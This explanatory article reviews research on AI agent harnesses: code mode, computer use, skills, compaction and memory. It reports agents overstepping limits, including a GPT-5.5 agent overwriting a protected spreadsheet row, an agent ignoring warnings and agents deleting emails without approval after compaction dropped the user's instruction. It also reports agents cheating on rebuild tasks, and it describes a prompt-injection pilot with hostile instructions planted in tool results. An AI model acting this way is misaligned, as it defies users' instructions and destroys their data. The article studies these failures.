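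Code mode both introduced scripts and replaced the 42 loaded definitions with a search, so comparing it with plain calls doesn't isolate the effect of scripts. The two router configurations isolate it better because the model starts from the same short list of tools in both. There, scripts raised Qwen's success from 82.4% to 98.3% and cut its tokens by more than half. Gemma and Nemotron also did better with scripts, but their gains in U were no longer statistically significant once Rai accounted for similarity between tasks from the same template.

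Rai had added a short description to each tool function of what it returns, such as the names and types of the fields. Without these hints, a function's definition specified only that it returned a dictionary or a list, and success in code mode fell by 22.7 points for Gemma, to 66.4%, and by 39.5 points for Nemotron, to 16.0%. Both models then did worse than with plain calls. Qwen lost only 1.7 points, which could be chance.

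This is probably because the model has to write code that handles a tool's result before it has seen one. With a JSON call, the model reads the result and then decides what to do. A script that expects a field called `total` crashes if the tool returns `amount` instead. Many real tools would cause this problem because their definitions don't describe what they return. Rai wrote the hints by hand and tuned them on practice tasks, so the descriptions that servers supply may help less.

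Rai's study did not confirm its central hypothesis that a router in front of code mode would beat code mode alone. After Rai doubled the number of tasks to 238, the router's effect on U was −0.028 for Qwen, +0.099 for Gemma and +0.109 for Nemotron, none of them significant. Rai had estimated in the protocol that detecting small differences would take about 300 tasks, so a modest benefit for the two weaker models remains possible. Qwen had little to gain because it already succeeded on nearly every task and the router took about a second and a half per decision. Even with a perfect router that supplied exactly the right tools, Nemotron succeeded on only 68.1% of tasks, so most of its remaining failures had some other cause.

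The benefit of code mode also depends on the number of tools. In a test of ten tasks with 200 tools, Qwen used about 148,000 tokens per task with plain calls and 7,800 with code mode. With 2,000 tools, the definitions for plain calls overflowed its context window, but it still completed nine of the ten tasks with code mode. A harness with tool search would have avoided the overflow without any scripts.

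Rai also planted hostile instructions in tool results, in a small pilot with one model and six tasks. The attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with plain calls and 9.3% with code mode, a difference that could be due to chance. None succeeded with the router and code mode together, largely because the short list usually lacked the tools the attacker needed.

The simulated tools returned instantly and the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the gains may not be the same size for commercial agents on real servers. The finding about return values probably still applies, at least for weaker models, because a script that uses a tool's result has to match what the tool returns.

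### The shell in coding agents

Coding agents usually have special tools for reading, searching and editing files, although a shell can do all of this. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested how much the special tools add. They ran Claude Code and Codex with their normal tools, with a shell and read-only file tools, and with a single tool that runs code. The tasks were 100 repairs to real software projects and a set of computing problems.

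Pass rates stayed within three points in every comparison, but costs varied. With Claude Code, the single code tool cost about 25% less than the cheapest alternative on the computing problems and 14% more on the repairs, though the latter difference wasn't statistically significant. With Codex, it cost 20% less on the repairs. Special tools raised success in 2024, when SWE-agent's designers measured a gain of 10.7 points over a plain shell, but later models needed them less. Yang and colleagues cite a harness of about 100 lines, with only a shell, that solves more than 74% of a well-known set of repair tasks.

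For anyone trying to limit an agent, the shell-only result matters more than the costs. The agent with only a shell repaired code as often as the one with a file-editing tool. Removing a specific tool does little to restrict what an agent can do if it still has a general one.

### Control of a screen or browser

Much software offers neither tools nor a command line. The studio's paper supplier may take orders only through its website, and old accounts may be in a desktop program that works only through its windows. Agents can operate such software through what AI companies call computer use. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which outputs an action, such as clicking at a pair of coordinates, typing some text or pressing a key. The harness sends the action to the operating system as if it came from a mouse or keyboard, then takes another screenshot, and the loop repeats.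 A browser agent works the same way but only inside a web browser.

The agent can then use nearly any program a person can, with the signed-in user's access. A `list_invoices` tool can only list invoices, but a browser signed in to the accounts website also shows the button that deletes them.

Some harnesses also give the model the accessibility tree, a structured list of a window's buttons, fields and values that applications provide for screen readers and similar aids. The model can then select a checkbox by name instead of estimating its position. The tree is often incomplete because it contains only what the application supplies.

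OSWorld, a benchmark from the XLANG Lab, measures how well agents do this. The original tasks take a person about two minutes, and several model makers report scores above the human level on a corrected version, as *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes the lab's harder successor, which has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a policy document, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges, and adapt when a new email changes the claim halfway through. The benchmark reports the share of tasks completed in full and a partial score based on about 27 checkpoints per task.

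Scores have risen quickly. In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. By October, *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported full completion of 35.2% of tasks with Claude Opus 5 and a partial score of 72.4% with GPT-6 Astra.

The newest results are for a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, on the subset of tasks that need no internet access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores of 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These can't be compared directly with the earlier scores, because the revision changed the task files and harness settings, according to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on the corresponding subset of OSWorld 2.0, so the revision may account for several points of the rise.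 Anthropic gives no figure for full completion, which on the earlier version was about half the partial score. Full completion matters because an expense claim with one wrong receipt earns most of the partial credit, but the employee still has to correct it.

### Where the screen is slower or less reliable

An agent can read 140 invoices with one tool call or one line of a script. On a website that shows 20 at a time, it has to view seven pages and click between them, and each view requires a model call with an image. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation of response times, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are shorter than the 1.6 hours a person typically needs, although the agents left much of the work unfinished. A 2025 study cited in *cua-speedrun* found that agents took longer than people on the short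 tasks of the original OSWorld.

To test what each way of acting contributes, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-5.4 code and shell tools, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with clicks, then removed the last two one at a time on the original OSWorld tasks. With everything available, the agent scored 65.6% in an average of 28.6 steps. Without the accessibility tree, it scored 62.8% and needed 33.3 steps. Without screenshots and clicks, it needed 32.2 steps but scored 66.1%, which is the same within normal variation, so using the screen saved steps on these tasks but didn't make the agent more successful.

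On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of tasks in full using the same interface with all three, compared with 31.4% using the standard screenshot loop, and at 20% lower cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitating how people use a computer makes agents slower and less successful. That seems right where another route exists, but the screen may be the only way to use the paper supplier's website.

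Screenshots also go out of date. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up drifted across a booking site. The model chose the right coordinates for the close button, but the button moved before the click arrived. Wang and colleagues' interface reduces this risk by comparing the current window layout with the last screenshot before each click. If the layout has changed, the harness blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

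Agents that bypass the visible interface skip the safeguards it often contains, such as locked cells, warnings and confirmation boxes. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed an approval that arrived by chat. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that these two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

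Newer models appear more careful. On OpenAI's internal safety test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% (lower is better).

### One approval for many actions

An ordinary tool call is easy to inspect because it has a name and arguments, which the harness can show to a person before running it. A script is harder to judge in advance because its effects depend on data nobody has looked at yet. Suppose the studio's owner approves a script that emails everyone with an overdue invoice, expecting 14 messages. If the payment records it reads are incomplete, the script also emails customers who have already paid. The owner never sees the list of recipients, and the list doesn't reach the model unless the script prints it.

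Rerunning a script that stopped halfway can also send some of the emails twice. Anthropic suggests making a tool callable from code when its calls can run in parallel or are safe to repeat, which would rule out sending email.

The harness can still keep some control over a script's tool calls. In Anthropic's design, it receives each call marked as coming from code, so it can log or refuse individual calls even when no person is watching. With a shell command, the harness may receive only a line of text. If that line starts a program that deletes or uploads files, those operations never appear as tool calls.

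Screen actions are also difficult to review, because a click at position 412, 688 can't be interpreted without the screenshot it refers to. Some agents issue several actions per step. In the June tests on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions per task in 103 steps, or nearly five per step.

The seven-line travel script makes 41 tool calls for a team of 20. If the agent also had an email tool, one more line inside the loop could send 20 messages, and that line would be the only sign of them for a person approving the script.

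## Skills, the written procedures an agent loads when needed

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads only for a certain kind of task. The studio's agent can list invoices, search the mailbox and run scripts, but it lacks the studio's rules for chasing debts. Suppose the owner allows clients a week's grace, never mentions lawyers and handles disputed bills in person. With these rules in a skill, the owner doesn't have to repeat them in every request or put them in the agent's general instructions, where they would use up context during every unrelated job.

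### What a skill contains and how it loads

Anthropic developed the format and made it an open standard in December 2025. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the folder must contain a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, and the instructions follow in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. The studio's SKILL.md might look like this:

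```markdown
---
name: overdue-invoices
description: Finds unpaid invoices and drafts reminders. Use when the
  user asks about late payments, debts or chasing clients.
---
1. List open invoices more than 7 days past their due date.
2. Run scripts/match_payments.py to catch mistyped references.
3. Search the mailbox for disputes. Leave disputed bills to the owner.
4. Draft each reminder from assets/reminder.txt. If a debt is over
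   60 days old, read references/late-fees.md first.
```

A skill loads in three stages, known in Agent Skills as progressive disclosure. At startup, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the context, about 100 tokens each. When the owner asks who still owes money, the model can see that the description fits and read the rest of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the late-fee rules only if it finds an old debt, and it can run the matching script without reading the code. Fifty skills of the maximum recommended length would fill 250,000 tokens if the harness loaded them whole, while their names and descriptions take about 5,000.

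As with tool search, the model has to judge whether a skill is relevant from a few words of description. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor example. A good description names the operations the skill covers and the words a user is likely to use. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification tiny and "quite heavily under-specified". The specification leaves many details to each harness, so the same folder can work better in one product than in another.

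*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether the staged layout itself helps. For 82 tasks, it compared two versions of a skill with the same knowledge, one in a single long file and the other in a short main file that pointed to others. Agents using the split version opened an average of 3.85 separate resources per run, up from 1.18. They also passed 17 more of 410 runs, a gain of four percentage points that could be partly due to chance. The split version helped less when success depended on exact output formats or numerical thresholds, so it makes sense to keep such details in the main file.

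### Know-how without new access

Unlike a tool, a skill consists only of text and files, which the model uses through tools it already has. If the studio's harness has no email tool, the skill can't add one, so step 4 ends with a draft. The matching script runs through the agent's shell or code tool, under the same file and network limits as any other code. The agent could have written the script itself, though perhaps not as well.

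The survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four components: a condition for when it applies, a policy for choosing actions, a condition for stopping, and an interface for calling it. Most skill folders follow this definition only loosely. The description serves as the applicability condition and the instructions as the policy, but the format has no field for parameters or a stopping rule, so the model decides when the job is done.

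A skill can still change what an agent achieves with its access. An agent with a shell and an internet connection could always have queried the US regulator's database of company filings, but without a skill it might never have found the right address or understood the format. The specification also has an experimental field, `allowed-tools`, which doesn't expand the action space but lists tools the agent may run without a person's approval. A malicious skill can turn the agent's existing access against its user, as other hostile instructions can.

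### How much expert-written skills help

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used *SkillsBench*, a benchmark of 87 tasks in eight fields, to measure how much skills improve agents' work. They estimate that all but six of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. Each task runs in a fresh container with fixed data, and a test script decides whether the result passes. Every agent attempted each task three times without skills and three times with expert-written skills available. The task instructions never named the skills, so the agent had to notice them.

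Across 18 pairs of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, but the gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. To compare agents with different starting points, Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the skills covered:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

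GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, improved from 51.5% to 67.3%, so g, the share of the original shortfall that was closed, was about 33%. The average g was 25.5%, which left roughly three-quarters of the shortfall even with expert help.

The harness affected how much a model gained from skills. Skills raised the share of runs Claude Opus 4.7 passed from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code, and from 42.1% to 53.1% in OpenHands. The agent opened a skill slightly more often in OpenHands, so the smaller gain there came from how it used the instructions after reading them.

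Skills helped most in natural science, where they raised the pass rate by 28.8 points, from 42.0% to 70.8%. The gain was 11.6 points in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contains far more about programming than about specialised laboratory or signal-processing methods. Each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

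One task asked for an analysis of hedge funds' regulatory filings. No agent passed it without skills, because agents either failed to find the right filings or misread the tables. The pass rate rose to 68.5% when agents had a skill that documented the regulator's data service, the structure of the filings and a method for comparing quarters.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills. In an adaptive cruise control task, for instance, the skill recommended a demanding optimisation method when a simpler one would have worked. Other skills led the model away from a better approach it would have taken on its own, or required software that the agent couldn't debug. These explanations come from reading a selection of runs. Some of the 13 drops may also be due to chance, since the largest, 7.4 points, is a difference of four runs out of 54.

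Tasks with shorter skills gained more. Those with compact or standard-length documentation gained about 20 points, while the five with the longest documentation gained 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer. Each group contains different tasks, so the longest skills may have come with tasks where instructions could help little.

### Expert skills as near-solutions

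Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that SkillsBench overstates how well skills work in ordinary use. Their example is a task to find the days when rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. One of the task's skills explains how to download water levels, another gives the exact address of the flood thresholds, and a third has code for counting the flood days. Together they come close to a step-by-step solution.

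SkillsBench has rules against this. Contributors must write skills for a class of problems, independently of the benchmark task. An automated check rejects skills that contain a task's filenames, constants, expected outputs or exact commands, and human reviewers then examine the submission. Only 87 of 400 submissions passed. These rules keep the answer out of the skill, but a set of general skills can still cover every step of the task, as in the flood example.

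The choice of tasks also favours skills. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the contributor checklist requires a task to be "significantly easier with Skills". Li and colleagues also chose high-quality skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally. The 16.6-point gain is therefore an estimate for good skills on tasks where skills help, and they would probably help less with an agent's ordinary mix of work.

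### Finding a useful skill among thousands

To test less favourable conditions, Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and ran agents on 84 tasks from an earlier release of SkillsBench. They made the conditions harder in steps. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had these results:

| Condition | Pass rate | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| Expert skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
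| Expert skills, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| Expert skills mixed with similar public ones | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| Agent searches a library that includes the expert skills | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| Agent searches public skills only | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | |

Much of the loss occurred even when the agent had the right skills available. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the expert skills in 49% of runs, and in only 31% when other skills were mixed in. Having to search for skills added to the loss. The best search method, in which the model wrote its own queries, inspected the candidates and searched again, returned only 65.5% of the expert skills in its top five results. A single search on the task description found 47.0%.

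With public skills alone, Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of runs, so in most runs it worked as if it had none. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 loaded skills more often but scored below their own baselines, Kimi at 19.8% against 21.8% and Qwen at 19.7% against 20.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because with 252 runs per condition the drops are about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen.

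Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, which seems to conflict with these results. They counted a run as using skills if the agent opened at least one, and their agents had only the few skills written for the task. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened a skill in only 54% of runs. It passed 68.7% of the runs in which it opened a skill, compared with 52.8% of all runs.

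The two studies together suggest that the fit between skill and task matters more than the number of skills. A studio that writes five skills for jobs it does every month is close to the conditions in which Claude gained 15 points or more. Someone who installs hundreds of public skills and hopes that one will suit a new problem should expect a gain closer to 3 points. Even a skill that fits the task can conflict with a project's own conventions. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) summarizes tests on software projects in which many skills helped little and some did harm when their advice caused such conflicts.

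Adapting skills to the task recovered some of the loss. Liu and colleagues had the agent attempt the task, judge which of the skills it had found were useful, and combine their good parts into a new skill before starting again. When the library included the expert skills, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. When the library held only public skills, Claude gained nothing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general set of command-line tasks with no expert skills, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with public ones and 65.5% after adaptation. Part of the last gain may come from having already attempted the task once.

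### Skills that agents write for themselves

If a good skill has to fit the task, an agent could in principle write its own. Li and colleagues tested this with three model-harness pairs. In one session, the agent received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and was told to write a skill without solving the task. In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task using that skill.

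| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues read a small sample of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent solving the task never opened the skill. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort needed for the task. In one case, an agent produced a correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder, because it had been told not to solve the task, and never delivered it.

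Some skills also stated mistakes confidently. One gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them, and both agents that ran the script submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues add that the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so this is not a clear-cut mistake.

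These findings don't fully explain the drop. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as one without any, so unread skills can explain the lack of improvement but not the decline. The experiment also simultaneously tested how well models write skills and how well this two-session arrangement works.

In *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), agents gained almost nothing from skills they wrote themselves for investment tasks. They loaded these skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding one model that failed every task, but their mean score was 0.371, compared with 0.366 with no skills and 0.528 with expert-written ones. The median run with self-written skills also used twice as many tokens as with no skills.

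The expert packages in this test came with working calculation scripts and finance tools that the other agents lacked, so the comparison overstates the value of the written advice. The scripts mattered because they took figures directly from the task data, while models can't reliably copy large tables of numbers. One portfolio calculation needs a grid of 900 values, and small copying errors change the answer. Gains were largest in portfolio construction (0.278) and smallest in the analysis of company accounts (0.054), where agents could already do much of the work.

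### Revising skills with and without test results

A skill that a model writes for itself may add little because it mostly records what the model would have done anyway. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. Six models rewrote expert skills 30 times, with instructions to improve the text but no test results. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite, and from 40.2% to 25.7% over all 30. On a set of medical calculations, the models ended up scoring 78.7% with the rewritten skills, compared with 81.1% with no skills.

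To see what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's. They then split each expert skill into items, such as a paragraph or a command, and checked how many of the ten contained each item. Items that appeared in all ten survived the 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for items that only the expert had supplied.

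Restoring the items that only the expert had supplied recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. This is good evidence that a skill's value lies largely in what the model wouldn't write unprompted. Guo and colleagues also left the original skills intact and marked the expert-only items for the agent's attention, which raised the pass rate by 4.8 points.

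Revising skills works much better when each change must pass test runs. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies the records of earlier attempts, diagnoses a failure and writes one or two revised skills. New runs test the revisions, and a separate reviewer rejects any that change nothing of substance or that the agent never opened. The process stops after at most four revisions. The instructions for this process are themselves a skill, which the agent had improved in the same way on other tasks.

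With GPT-6 Luna in Codex, the learned skills passed 60.7% of runs on 83 SkillsBench tasks. Expert skills passed 56.4%, no skills 45.5%, and skills that the agent wrote once without testing 42.9%. The averages conceal large differences between fields:

| Field (tasks) | No skills | Expert-written | Learned over test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
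| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Software (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |

Expert-written skills did better in natural science, cybersecurity and finance, perhaps because an agent can't easily discover an established method or an obscure data source by trial and error. Repeated runs can expose a faulty script or a missed requirement, which may be why learned skills did so well in software and mathematics. Some of the learned skills' lead may also come from each one serving a single benchmark task, whereas SkillsBench requires experts to write for a whole class of tasks.

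On a subset of tasks where the method had already worked well, raising the limit from one revision to eight increased the pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%. With the usual limit of four, each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens to produce. That much computation makes sense for a job that recurs often but not for a single request.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods for learning skills. One of them, Trace2Skill, bases its edits on past runs but doesn't test them. It saves any new version of the file that isn't empty and differs from the old one, so an edit could delete an expert's most useful line and still be saved.

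Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks a program can score reliably. The studio could use the method to improve its payment-matching script by running the script on last year's ledger, where the owner already knows which payments belong to which invoices. The studio would have no reliable score for the tone of a reminder to a client it wants to keep.

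## Memory within a task and across sessions

A skill holds knowledge from before the job began, but an agent also has to keep track of what happens during the job, such as which clients it has written to, who promised to pay by Friday and what the owner told it not to do. The model retains none of this between calls, so the harness has to put it back into the context.

During a long task, the harness has to shorten the conversation before it overflows the context window. Many developers shorten it sooner because response quality falls as the conversation grows, a reason Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives for keeping the context small. Carrying memory into a new session is harder, because the session starts with an empty conversation and can draw only on what the harness saved elsewhere.

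### Shortening a long conversation

The usual method for continuing a task when the context window fills up is called compaction. After each turn, the harness compares the token count with a threshold, usually 90–95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). When the count passes the threshold, the harness asks the model to summarise its work, discards the conversation and starts a new one that contains the summary.

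*RECAP* (2026) prompts the model for "a handoff summary for another agent" that includes the progress so far, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. The wording fits because, after compaction, the model has no more access to the old conversation than a different model would. RECAP's harness also keeps the original task prompt and the latest action with its result. OpenCode, the open-source coding harness that Salle and colleagues used, keeps only its general instructions and the summary. Developers who use OpenAI's version can't check what was kept, because OpenAI encrypts the compacted state and doesn't intend people to read it.

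Clearing old tool results takes less compute because no model has to write anything. OpenCode can keep the newest results, up to about 40,000 tokens, and replace older ones with a short placeholder. The tool's name and arguments remain, so the model can see that it opened a file and can open it again. But it can't recover the earlier contents of a web page that has since changed.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that clearing old tool results from an agent's context improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, or by 39% when combined with a tool for saving notes. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. For coding agents, *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that hiding old tool results was as efficient as having a model summarise them.

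The agent can also write notes to files as it works, such as a list of the clients it has already emailed. The files survive compaction, but they omit anything the model didn't write down. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its saved notes into the conversation, whichever is less. The agent must open the file to see the rest.

### What compaction loses

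Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction harms long tasks. Their agents reproduced machine-learning papers, rebuilt command-line programs without seeing the source code, and trained small language models. The threshold for compaction ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, and no more than about twice at the highest.

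Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on the paper tasks at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The tests used only a few tasks, with two runs of each per setting, so they could have missed modest differences.

No other method beat the ordinary summary. In one variant, the harness saved the whole conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it, so nothing was permanently lost. This did not help, and on the paper tasks GPT-5.3-Codex's score dropped to about 0.24. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

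Salle and colleagues attribute the mostly stable scores to the design of the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's work sits in files it can reread. But rules often exist only in the conversation. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The lost rules can't explain why agents began to cheat in these runs, because the cheating started before the first summary.

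*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence of harm. The study followed up an incident from February 2026, in which an alignment director at Meta described how OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, a user asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke a rule that was in its context.

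Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived in 44 real coding sessions. Part of the gap arises because many constraints in the real sessions described what to build. Summaries dropped only 6% of those, compared with about 36% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also used mostly small open-weight models and placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. A strong model in a commercial harness probably loses far less than 83% of such instructions, but losing a third of the user's prohibitions would still be serious for an agent that can delete things.

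Keeping standing instructions in a separate list prevents most of the loss that summarizing causes. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing instructions into a list, which the harness appended after each summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived. In multiple-choice tests of what to do next, the share of answers that respected the instruction rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

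Summaries can also add things that never happened. Most of the 29 compaction prompts surveyed in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) ask for decisions and next steps, and much of the reasoning that models write in response is not based on anything the agent observed. Most failed runs followed a specific entry in a summary. If the model guesses while summarising that a client has gone out of business, it will later treat the guess as fact. As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nothing in the compacted text reveals such an error. The harness can catch it only by checking each entry against the full conversation before discarding the original.

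### Insert and Query

Memory across sessions requires saving what happened and later finding the part that matters. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, reduce this to two operations:

M_j = Insert(M_{j−1}, h_j)

c = Query(M, q)

Insert takes h_j, the record of one finished run, and updates the store from M_{j−1} to M_j. Query takes a question q and returns a limited amount of evidence c, which the harness adds to the context. The model works from c without seeing the original runs. Insert can discard a detail that later matters, and Query can miss a detail that the store still holds.

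In a well-designed system, the insert operation adds a record and also removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes what is no longer needed, as Du (2026) explains in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Querying is hard partly because the current request is often a poor search phrase. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share no words with the question.

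The simplest systems follow fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns and returning the most similar records. The idea of letting the model manage its own memory goes back to MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues published in 2023. They modelled it on an operating system, which moves data between fast memory and disk. The context window served as main memory, while a searchable database of past messages and an archive indexed by embeddings served as disk. The model decided when to use its tools for editing the notes that stayed in its context and for searching the archive. Du notes that how well such a system works depends on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the prompt documents the tools.

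### Three kinds of store

Many memory systems store short texts and search them by embedding. Mem0, for example, uses a model to extract separate facts from a conversation, such as "User is vegetarian and dairy-free", and later returns those closest in meaning to the query. The search takes a fraction of a second, but similarity doesn't account for time, so a search for a client's address can return both the old and the new one.

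Other systems link their records. Zep builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them, with timestamps, and marks an outdated relation as invalid instead of deleting it. A-MEM links related notes, so a search can move from a matching note to its neighbours. A model has to extract these structures when it inserts a record, which takes time and can leave out facts that don't fit the format.

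The third option is to store memory as plain files. Insert saves each run record unchanged, so nothing is lost at that step. But each query becomes a small agent task, in which a coding agent searches the files with the commands it would use on a software project, opens the promising ones and copies out the relevant passages.

### LongMemEval-V2

Wu and colleagues built LongMemEval-V2 to measure whether a memory system can give an agent the knowledge of an experienced colleague. They collected 1,540 records of agents working on a shopping site, its administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a system for handling office requests. They then wrote 451 questions by hand from these records. Some are about what a page contains or how it changes after an action, and others are about the steps of a job or a recurring pitfall that has caught a new worker. Another group contains false assumptions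 that the model should notice.

Each question comes with a history of 100 or about 500 run records, up to 115 million tokens in total. On average, 1.4 of those records are enough to answer it. Without the history, leading models answered at most 14.1% of the questions, so general knowledge was little help. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the final answers from the evidence each memory system returned.

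| Memory system | 100 runs | About 500 runs | Average | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search over excerpts and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 48.5% | under 1 s |
| AgentRunbook-R (three embedding stores, with a model writing the searches) | 58.6% | 57.0% | 57.8% | 26 s |
| Codex searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 69.3% | 182 s |
| AgentRunbook-C (Codex adapted for memory search) | 74.9% | 70.1% | 72.5% | 124 s |

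The first row is the best standard retrieval system, and the third is an off-the-shelf coding agent not designed for memory. Wu and colleagues adapted the agent by adding written instructions for the job, an overview of the files and a script for common searches. The adapted version was about a third faster. Its lead in accuracy was clear on the smaller history but only 1.4 points on the larger one, which could be chance.

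Some of the off-the-shelf agent's 12-point lead over AgentRunbook-R may come from its stronger model rather than from storing information in files. GPT-5.4-mini with increased reasoning effort ran the file searches, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B ran the searches in AgentRunbook-R. In a preliminary test that excluded questions with false assumptions, Codex answered 89.7% correctly when it received only the relevant run records. Much of the remaining error in the main test therefore probably comes from failing to find the right records among hundreds.

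A three-minute memory query is acceptable for an overnight job but not for a conversation. An agent that queried its memory ten times during a task would spend half an hour on lookups.

### Tasks that build on earlier tasks

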